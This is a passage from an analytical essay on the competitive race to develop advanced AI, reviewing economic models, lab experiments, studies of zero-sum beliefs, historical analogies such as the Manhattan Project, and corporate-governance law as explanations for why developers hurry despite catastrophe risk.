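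Tan's arithmetic is right, but Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −1.2, so a country that expected its rival to wait would wait as well. Tan has therefore described the bad equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas each side now takes the other's acceleration for granted. This is a good argument against stopping alone, and it explains why fear of disaster has not slowed anyone down much. It is weaker against stopping together, because the two countries could agree to stop on the same date, just as drivers can all switch sides of the road at once even though none has reason to switch alone.

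In Tan's account, a well-meaning developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to be first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%, the premium is a tenth of the harm from a disaster, or 0.9 in the first example. That raises the advantage of going first from 0.6 to 1.5. The premium grows with how bad a developer thinks the disaster would be, so the developers who fear it most can also be the most eager to race. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, though at most one can be right. In the LessWrong game, this belief also makes a pause harder, raising the trust required at p = 20% from 44% to about 55%.

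Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail, so proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would make coming second less frightening. With these figures, a share of about 39% would be enough to stop countries from deploying before deployment is worthwhile for the two combined. The second is a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. In theory the deposit should be twice the cost of disaster. Tan admits nobody could pay that if the disaster were global ruin, but even a smaller deposit would discourage early deployment.

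Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The threshold calculation gives more reason for hope, since an accident that convinced both sides that the danger was 20% rather than 5% would turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The two sides would still have to trust each other enough to cooperate.

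### Does transparency help?

Openness about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With two teams in full enmity (e = 1) and a race where capability matters a great deal (µ = 5), the chance of disaster is about 5% if each team knows only its own capability. It rises to about 19% if everyone's capability is public, because even strong teams then cut corners on safety when they are closely matched.

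Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this result depends partly on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume the better performer always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their main example, with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above 6 on their scale. At 6, a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95%. Below 6, luck matters more and a small cut in safety does little to improve a team's chance of winning, so close rivals who can see each other become more careful, and public information is safer than private.

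They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the Americans sped up and launched their own satellite four months later. These examples were chosen to fit a theory and don't test it, but they make it hard to believe that openness always calms a race or always intensifies it.

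The AI race may be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and AI may fit that description if more computing power predictably produces better models, as Anthropic assumes in its case for restricting chips. Publishing exactly how close the leading developers are to one another could then make them less careful.

But in both of these models the teams choose their safety level only once, so they cannot use the information to reward restraint or respond to a betrayal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model teams can do this, and openness helps. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds a complication when a company that stops cannot start again. If news of a rival's decision to stop arrives too slowly or unreliably, both companies may race until disaster is certain. With precise monitoring both eventually stop,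 but each would prefer to stop second, so it waits for proof that the other has stopped. Even with monitoring, both keep racing until disaster if each thinks its rival is probably too irrational to stop.

Tan expects openness to help early in a race and hurt at the end. A country can take its time if it can verify that its rival is years from AGI, but it may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that the rival is about to deploy. Tan would therefore combine verification with a shared prize.

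These results are easier to reconcile if one separates information about a rival's capability from information about whether it is keeping to an agreed speed. A developer can use the first to judge how much it could gain by cutting corners. An agreement needs the second, so that each developer knows whether its restraint is being returned. An embedded evaluator could in principle confirm to competitors that a company has kept to the limit without revealing much about its capability, by keeping its test scores private. If the evaluator reports only to its host, rivals still won't know whether the company is complying.

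## Would developers seeking wealth slow down if they had no rivals?

The companies in the AI race have both owners to enrich and competitors to beat, so their conduct alone does not show which of the two makes them hurry. Separating the causes means changing one at a time, which gives four cases:

- Wealth-seeking rivals compete for profit, as the American developers largely do.
- Rivals without a profit aim compete for something else, such as security, as states do.
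- A wealth-seeking monopolist has owners to enrich but nobody to beat.
- A cartel is a group of wealth-seeking companies that choose their speed together to maximise their combined wealth.

The table shows what three explanations of the race predict. Optimism here means believing that AI's benefits are large and its dangers small.

| Case | Wealth is the cause | Rivalry is the cause | Optimism is the cause |
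|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking rivals | fast | fast | fast |
| Rivals without a profit aim | slow | fast | fast |
| Wealth-seeking monopolist | fast | slow | fast |
| Cartel | fast | slow | fast |

### The same greed with and without a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies that can release a new AI immediately or test it first. Suppose a new AI has a 10% chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns $1 billion in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs $10 billion in damages. Testing takes one period and always correctly shows whether the AI is safe.

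A monopolist that releases at once expects to lose $100 million in the first period (0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion). It expects to earn $900 million in the second, because it would withdraw the product if it proved unsafe. Its expected total is $800 million, compared with $900 million if it tests first, so it tests first.

Now add an equally greedy rival whose technology is so similar that both products are safe or neither is. A company that releases first keeps 75% of the customers, and companies that release together split the profits and the damages. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

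| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 450, 450 | 225, 575 |
| **A releases at once** | 575, 225 | 400, 400 |

The two companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both skip the tests, although each would earn more if both ran them. A cartel would therefore run the tests. The owners would be just as greedy in a cartel, so only competition explains why they rush.

Rivalry can also slow a release. If a company's own tests are unreliable, it may prefer to let its rival release first and see what happens. In the general version of the model, rivals rush when the risk is fairly low and wait to learn from each other when it is higher. When the risk is higher still, no company releases early, with or without competition.

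### Rivals without shareholders

The builders of the atomic bomb had no shareholders, but they still went ahead even though some of them feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued after the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

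In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the least restricted version determines the danger to everyone. All players end up with restrictions as loose as the most reckless player wants, because anyone stricter gives up power without making the world safer. If a small advantage is decisive enough, they drop all restrictions, even if they care far more about surviving than winning. A lone developer would choose complete safety, because restrictions would have no downside for it.

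A race can therefore happen without the pursuit of wealth. But removing a rival may not do much to slow a developer down. The Americans started their atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb, yet they tested their own in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. They were still at war with Japan.

### Three developers and one prize

The economist Li Gan built a model that puts numbers on the difference between rivals and a cartel. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three developers, all of which want only to maximise their expected wealth:

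1. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety gets 5%, and the developer chooses how to split the rest.
2. The race covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If capability research gets 50%, this takes 18 months.
3. The hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe. It rises as AI becomes more capable and as it improves faster, but a year of safety research cuts it by about 64% at every later level of capability. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out all three.
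4. Half of the industry's eventual value is a prize for one winner, and the developers share the rest equally. Arriving early improves the odds. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.

A developer will delay by a month only if the delay removes enough danger, and Gan calls the required amount the hurdle. Waiting a month costs a racing developer 0.25% of its expected wealth because money later is worth less than money now, and about another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Its delay makes only its own AI safer, and that AI accounts for a third of the danger. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which would take it from 25% to about 27%.

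A cartel delays all three developers together, so none of them loses ground and all of their AIs become safer. The added safety only has to outweigh the 0.25% cost of waiting. The same is true for a monopolist, because it has no rival to lose the prize to and all the danger comes from its own AI.

| Who sets the speed | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
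| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers that each count all the danger they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three developers with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, set as a cartel would set it | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06%. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end this share allows more research than all of a developer's computers could have done at the start.

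The slow speed in the last row makes the developers themselves richest. Gan does not count customers' benefits or the harm that a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the developers. Three greedy companies would take almost four times as long if they formed a cartel as they would if they raced, because a company destroyed by a catastrophe earns nothing. Fudenberg and Koh found that two profit-seeking companies can slow down even without a formal cartel if the danger is high enough.

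Greed still matters because impatient owners accept more risk. Gan assumes that owners discount future wealth by 3% a year. If they discounted it by 9%, the cartel's hurdle would be 0.75%, and it would choose the speed in the third row, which carries a 12% chance of catastrophe. At 33% a year, it would choose the second row and accept a 33% chance of catastrophe, still far below the risk in the race. Danger may itself make people more impatient. Tan cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction leads people to value the future less and invest less in preventing extinction.

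### How much the contest explains

The contest for the prize and the hazard externality both make the racing developers faster than the cartel. In this model, the hazard externality is the part of a developer's danger that falls on the other two developers. The contest's share of the gap depends on which factor Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap.

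The order matters because the effects of the contest and the hazard externality multiply. The contest makes a month's delay a 2.5% loss, and the hazard externality triples that to 7.5%.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the common rule still cuts the chance from 25% to 3.8%, but the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. Both the externality and the contest would disappear if there were only one developer.

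One developer slowing down alone would reduce the risk, though by less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the cartel's speed, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35%, since each has only one serious competitor left. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

More safety research also helps, but racing developers respond to it by speeding up. If all three had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4.1% if they also had a common rule on speed. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will slow the race.

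In theory, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every developer shared its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would make all three systems more dangerous, so each would want the cartel's speed. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it leaves out people who would misuse the published findings.

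### A race fitted to its own speed

The main weakness of Gan's model is that it assumes the racing speed it is meant to explain. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. Waiting and the hazard externality explain a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5%.

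The model's estimate of the contest's strength would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes developers hurry, such as impatient owners, or leaders who want to cure diseases or think the danger is small. The result is how strong the contest would have to be if it were the only cause of haste. An independent estimate, for example of how much business a developer loses when it releases an AI model a month late, would make the result much more convincing.

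### More competitors

In the University of Chicago model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more competitors make development faster and less safe, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. The model does not start from an assumed speed.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose the winner gains 10 from success and every company loses 40 from doom. If two companies run a 12% risk, the expected value for the winner is 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = 4. If four companies take fewer precautions and run a 24% risk, it falls to −2. But a company that drops out would still face doom if the others ran the same risk, and it would lose its chance of winning. Companies therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda explains in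 UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the school where two of the three economists work.

This is Tan's suicide region with companies in place of countries, and it is a difficulty for the view that the pursuit of wealth is the whole problem. Past the critical number, the race makes the owners poorer on average, so an investor with shares in every developer should want them all to stop.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, because each company can do more safety work, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Restricting chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

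Polborn, a co-author of that paper, had earlier reached nearly the opposite result. In his 2025 model, if winning is worth little compared with survival, two players are more reckless than three or more, because with more players a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. In the 2026 model, by contrast, safety uses up resources, which companies with more rivals find harder to spare.

The models' results are more similar for the change from one developer to two. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is about 6% with one developer, 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. If that pattern is right, merging four developers into two would reduce the danger, but most of it would remain.

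### Optimists with nobody to beat

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that ordinary gain explains the speed of AI development without a coordination trap. He argued this in May 2025 in Effective Altruism Forum comments replying to Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025). An unsafe AI would kill the people who built it, Barnett writes, so they cannot leave the harm to others as a factory does when it dumps waste into a river. They also share in benefits such as higher incomes and earlier cures. In his view, if they still hurry, they must think the danger is small or the benefits are large. He calls the disagreement "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that it is about facts rather than conflicting interests.

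Barnett bases this on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. Such a model is a good guide to what humanity should want, but it cannot show that rivals would choose the same speed. Developers who share a danger also don't necessarily take into account all the harm it would do. In Gan's model, for example, developers race even though a catastrophe would kill all of them.

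Still, Gan's figures give Barnett's argument some support. If racing carried only a 10% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding it by just 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% hurdle they would face with no prize for speed, so they would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. A cartel with a 0.25% hurdle would still go slower, but if its owners discounted the future at 9% a year, its hurdle would also be 0.75% and it would hurry too. An impatient and fairly optimistic monopolist could therefore develop AI as fast as today's rivals do.

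Many people in the field are about that optimistic. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these cover AI in general, and an all-out race should be more dangerous.

Barnett also argued that if developers really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for international limits while moving as fast as they could themselves. He knew of no such lobbying, but by September 2026 Axios was reporting that AI leaders were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. This is evidence against his view, because a developer that had only become more worried could have slowed down by itself. The evidence is weaker if the leaders do not mean it, and some of their companies have lobbied against binding rules.

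Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have not simply agreed to pause, since all four say that AI poses a huge risk. She thinks such powerful people could probably win over the others they need, including China's leader. An agreement may be harder to reach than she thinks. Barnett would answer that the four do not want a pause enough.

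### Why a monopolist might still go too fast

Google is the closest thing to a real test. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that Google had to move "conservatively" with its own chatbot because of the company's size and the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Two Google researchers had already had a working chatbot for about two years. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* cites a report that executives feared for the company's search advertising business, worth more than $200 billion.

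Then ChatGPT's success threatened Google's hold on search. Fortune (2023) reported that Google declared a "code red" and announced a test version of its chatbot Bard in early February, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Pichai now attributes the earlier delay to safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Whatever the reason for the delay, Google had the same owners before and after ChatGPT's release, so competition is the best explanation for the sudden hurry. But ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, which could have persuaded even a monopolist to release one. The delay also applied only to a product, not to Google's research.

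The danger that held Google back would have harmed Google itself. Choi and colleagues show that this matters because a monopolist ignores the benefit to customers and the harm to others. Suppose a safe AI is worth 1 to the company and 2 to its customers, and an unsafe one costs the company 10 and society as a whole 100. If nobody can test the AI first, the company will release it whenever the chance that it is unsafe is below 9.1% (1 ÷ 11), but the public would want it released only if the chance were below 2.9% (3 ÷ 103). If the harm to society were only 20, the public would accept a risk of up to 13%, and the monopolist would be too cautious, as Google may have been before ChatGPT.

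A monopolist goes too fast when its share of the total benefit is larger than its share of the total harm. This can happen with everyday harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI that makes fake intimate images, where the victims bear costs that the developer does not. A company without competitors would have just as little reason to prevent such harms.

Human extinction would cost the public far more than it would cost a company's owners. Anthropic's owners can lose at most the roughly $1.5 trillion the company is worth. If the average human life is worth $1 million, extinction would cost about $8,000 trillion, more than 5,000 times as much. Barnett's argument suggests counting shareholders' lives too, but adding a million of them to the owners' losses lowers the ratio only to about 3,200. Unless AI's total benefits were thousands of times the company's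 profit, a monopolist that cared only about its owners would accept far more risk than the public should.

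## Do attitudes and talk of a race make people take more risk?

The models of the race predict what developers would do if they calculated their own interests correctly, but people often don't. Critics of rivalrous attitudes believe that thinking competitively makes developers more careless. One way to test this is to put people in a small race and watch what they do.

### A race between strangers

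Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them up and told them to act as two companies competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. The game works as follows:

1. In each round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5.
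2. Each round also pays a small amount. Both players get 1 unit if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If only one chooses unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, there is a 20% chance that it ends, which makes nine rounds on average.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
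5. The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

For example, a winner who chose the unsafe option in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of a setback if the maximum is 60%.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe get 59 units each. If they always choose unsafe, each expects 61.2 units when the maximum risk is 10%, 27.2 when it is 60% and 6.8 when it is 90%. Yet even at 90%, one unsafe step against an opponent who always chooses safe raises a player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99, because being half a step ahead wins the whole prize and one unsafe step in nine carries only a 10% risk.

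Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe steps about 56% of the time at both risk levels. Before the race, each player had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70, and those who picked riskier gambles did not take more unsafe steps. The researchers added a version with a 10% maximum risk after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players in that version chose unsafe steps 64% of the time, a small increase given how much lower the risk was.

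### Copying a rival and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the most detailed analysis, a player who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time did so about 65% of the time if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the figure was only 57%, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

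Players also took more risk when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafe from 50% to about 57%. Only one of the four main regressions that included race position found a statistically significant effect of this kind. The same regression suggests that players who had just chosen unsafe took slightly more risk when they were ahead. The pattern also may not come from fear, because a player too far behind to win cannot suffer a setback and earns more in every round by choosing unsafe.

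These results are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. Someone who tests 20 nonexistent relationships, with a 5% chance of error each time, has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The copying effect appeared in several versions of the analysis, so it is more believable than such a chance finding, but researchers should predict it in advance and test it in a new experiment. That experiment would also have to separate cause from coincidence, since each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

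Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment did not vary it. Everyone had a rival, and the prize for beating that rival was always the same, so enmity, in terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, never changed. Measuring the effect of competitive pressure would require some pairs to play for a shared prize or some people to play alone. The setback also hurt only the winner, so the game had no hazard externality.

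The players were strangers with an average age of 28 who could not talk to each other and could earn a bonus of at most £5. AI companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and they meet the same rivals year after year, so we cannot use a laboratory game to estimate how often a company will cut corners. The results can still show that people with no shareholders and no grudge against their opponent will take the risky option more than half the time if the rules reward it. They are also weak evidence against blaming the race on reckless personalities, although people who rise to the top of AI companies may differ from those who answer online surveys.

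### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) put seven language models in the same game, with 60 player records for each model. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. Most of the seven models are small and cheap, so the results may not apply to their makers' best models.

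The models also responded very differently to the danger. The table shows how often five of them chose the unsafe option across the whole race, alongside the human results from the second round onwards.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
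| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more strongly than any of these, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied much more from one another than copies of the same model did. Human players showed all eleven of the common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

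When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, by contrast, measured appetite for risk made no visible difference. But a language model that follows an instruction to play a bold executive is doing what the user asked, so its choices are poor evidence about how real executives' attitudes affect them. Pham and colleagues also wrote prompts in which the executive believed that rivals could gain only at each other's expense. Those prompts would have been closer to a test of zero-sum beliefs, but they report no results for them.

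It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When Pham and colleagues told it different stories about the same game, its rate of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. Because the model had such trouble following the race, this apparent effect of rhetoric may be a reaction to incidental wording.

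### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

Neither race experiment measured whether people believed they were in a zero-sum contest. Economists and psychologists usually measure such beliefs with surveys. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked 20,400 US residents whether they agreed with four statements. One was that when one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less. The other three were about ethnic groups, income classes and people without American citizenship. Those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index. *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* used a different scale of eight statements, including "The successes of some people are usually the failures of others".

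People may accept one version of a zero-sum claim and reject another, so Smithson and Shou (2016), in *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements*, recommend asking about all four possible versions. A survey of AI executives should therefore ask both whether America loses when China gains and whether China loses when America gains.

A zero-sum belief is also different from a competitive personality, as the researcher Andrews Fearon explains in UBC Psychology's *New research*. An executive who loves to win may still expect the whole industry to prosper, while one who hates competition may believe that only one company will survive. If the critics are right about zero-sum beliefs, the second executive is more worrying than the first.

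Chinoy and colleagues found that young people, those with the lowest incomes, and people whose ancestors were enslaved tend to think in more zero-sum terms. Immigrants, their descendants, and people from upwardly mobile families do so less. In data from 72 countries, people who grew up during fast economic growth were also less zero-sum. If the same patterns held in the AI industry, its leaders, who are rich and often immigrants, would tend to be less zero-sum than the average American. But these are differences between group averages, and someone who sees most of life as positive-sum may still believe that the AI race will have one winner.

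In their review *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, Davidai and Tepper (2023) distinguish a general zero-sum outlook from zero-sum beliefs about a particular subject. They conclude that people are more likely to hold zero-sum beliefs when they feel threatened, when something seems scarce and when they do not think carefully. A hurried contest over scarce chips, in which each side fears what the other will do with the technology, meets all three conditions.

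In one of the experiments they review, Americans often believed that China gained at their country's expense, but were less likely to think that it gained at the expense of countries in which they had no stake. When researchers assured them that America was ahead, they saw the relationship as less zero-sum. This gives some support to those who want a large American lead, since a country secure in its lead may find it easier to cooperate. But the same lead would presumably make China's leaders feel more threatened, and any agreement would need China's consent too.

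### Can these beliefs change?

Short interventions can change what people do, at least for a while. In *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, Niella, Stier-Moses and Sigman (2016) had people play two rounds of a game in which competing was a poor strategy. Most people competed, but cooperation rose after the researchers reminded them that competing might not be the best choice. The researchers concluded that people had been competing out of habit rather than distrust. The same reminder would be false for developers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each developer does better by competing, whatever the others do.

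*Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) reports a preregistered British experiment in which exposing people to the idea that social and economic life is zero-sum made them less likely to donate to an international charity that fights poverty, although it did not clearly change the views they expressed. Among the same participants, those who already held zero-sum beliefs were more likely to say they supported redistribution. This survey result is the opposite of the experiment's effect on donations, which is a good reason not to treat links found in surveys as causes.

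It is less clear whether such changes last. In UChicago News' *Listen to grandma—life’s not a zero-sum game*, two teachers of a negotiation course said their students began by treating every negotiation as zero-sum and cooperated much more by the end of term, but this was an impression, not a controlled test. Davidai and Tepper report that people trained in economics are less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum, though people who already think this way may be the ones who choose to study economics. They call for more research on what zero-sum beliefs cause and how to reduce them in the long run.

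*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025), which covers 12 studies with 2,615 participants, reports that people consistently overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are. This error matters in a Stag Hunt such as the LessWrong game with a 20% risk of disaster, where a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If the true probability is 60% but the developer believes it is 40%, it will keep racing when it should pause. Telling each side what the other really thinks could then help even if neither changed its values.

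In *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews*, Gavrilets and Seabright (2025) used a mathematical model and found that accurate beliefs prevail when people meet at random, but that inaccurate ones can persist when people feel pressure to conform or deal mostly with others who think like them. This might describe AI researchers who work long hours among colleagues who share their view of the race, or officials in a security agency.

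### Talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was yet racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes it harder to discuss risks openly or work with the other side. If the talk started a real race, these dangers and the risk of conflict would grow. They wanted researchers to promote other ways of describing AI, such as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

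The mechanism is plausible, and the British experiment on donations shows that a general message about zero-sum competition can affect what people do. But giving a little less to charity is very different from releasing a dangerous AI. Fernández Domingos and Han told everyone in the race game the same story. A better test would use the same game but tell half the pairs that they were competing for supremacy and give the other half the same rules in neutral language.

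In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether the United States and China were in the race that American commentators described. He argued that there was little evidence that China was rushing to build superintelligence, and that claiming it was could lead it to do so. Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view in 2026. The two countries are certainly competing, but the dispute is over the narrower claim that China is rushing towards superintelligence and would not stop if America did.

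### The race against a German bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a race against a rival that had largely dropped out. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists who knew how good their German colleagues were feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But by early 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that August and built its enormous factories over the next three years. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

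The Manhattan Project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking his colleagues why they were staying. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it could save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. By then, motives other than fear of Germany were enough to keep the project going. Correcting a mistaken belief about China might similarly do little to slow AI companies that also have investors' money, careers and scientific ambitions at stake.

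The mistake was also reasonable. Nobody in Washington could have been sure in 1942 that the German effort had stalled, and a German success while the Allies waited could have been catastrophic. Someone who thinks there is even a one in ten chance that a hostile government is close to a decisive weapon has a strong reason to hurry. Better intelligence would have helped more than a friendlier attitude towards Nazi Germany.

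Moreover, some rivals are real. The Soviet Union was building up its own atomic project by 1943, had spies inside the American one and tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have continued even if the Americans had stopped once Germany was out of the race. But the Americans' race against Germany had also helped to alert him. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

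## Changing what AI companies are owned and run for

If the pursuit of wealth drives the race, one remedy is to give control of AI companies to people who do not profit from them. Another is to reduce how much the winner stands to gain. OpenAI has tried both, and Anthropic has mostly tried the first. The effect of either remedy depends partly on what the law already requires of directors, who supervise a company's executives.

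### How far directors must serve shareholders

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

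A dispute over the classified-advertising site craigslist shows a limit on running a for-profit company as a public service. In 2007 eBay owned 28.4% of craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest, ran the site and let people post most advertisements free. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service. eBay sued, and the judge cancelled the plan (Chandler 2010, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*). He ruled that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization" (Skadden 2010, *The eBay Decision*). But he did not order craigslist to charge for the advertisements it ran free.

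An older case, Dodge v. Ford, ended similarly. Henry Ford wanted to spend his company's profits on cheaper cars and more jobs, and said that his shareholders had made enough. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court made him pay them a special dividend of about $19 million, but let him keep expanding his factories. An article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1*, an American law review, notes that neither Ford nor craigslist's owners seriously tried to show how their choices would benefit shareholders.

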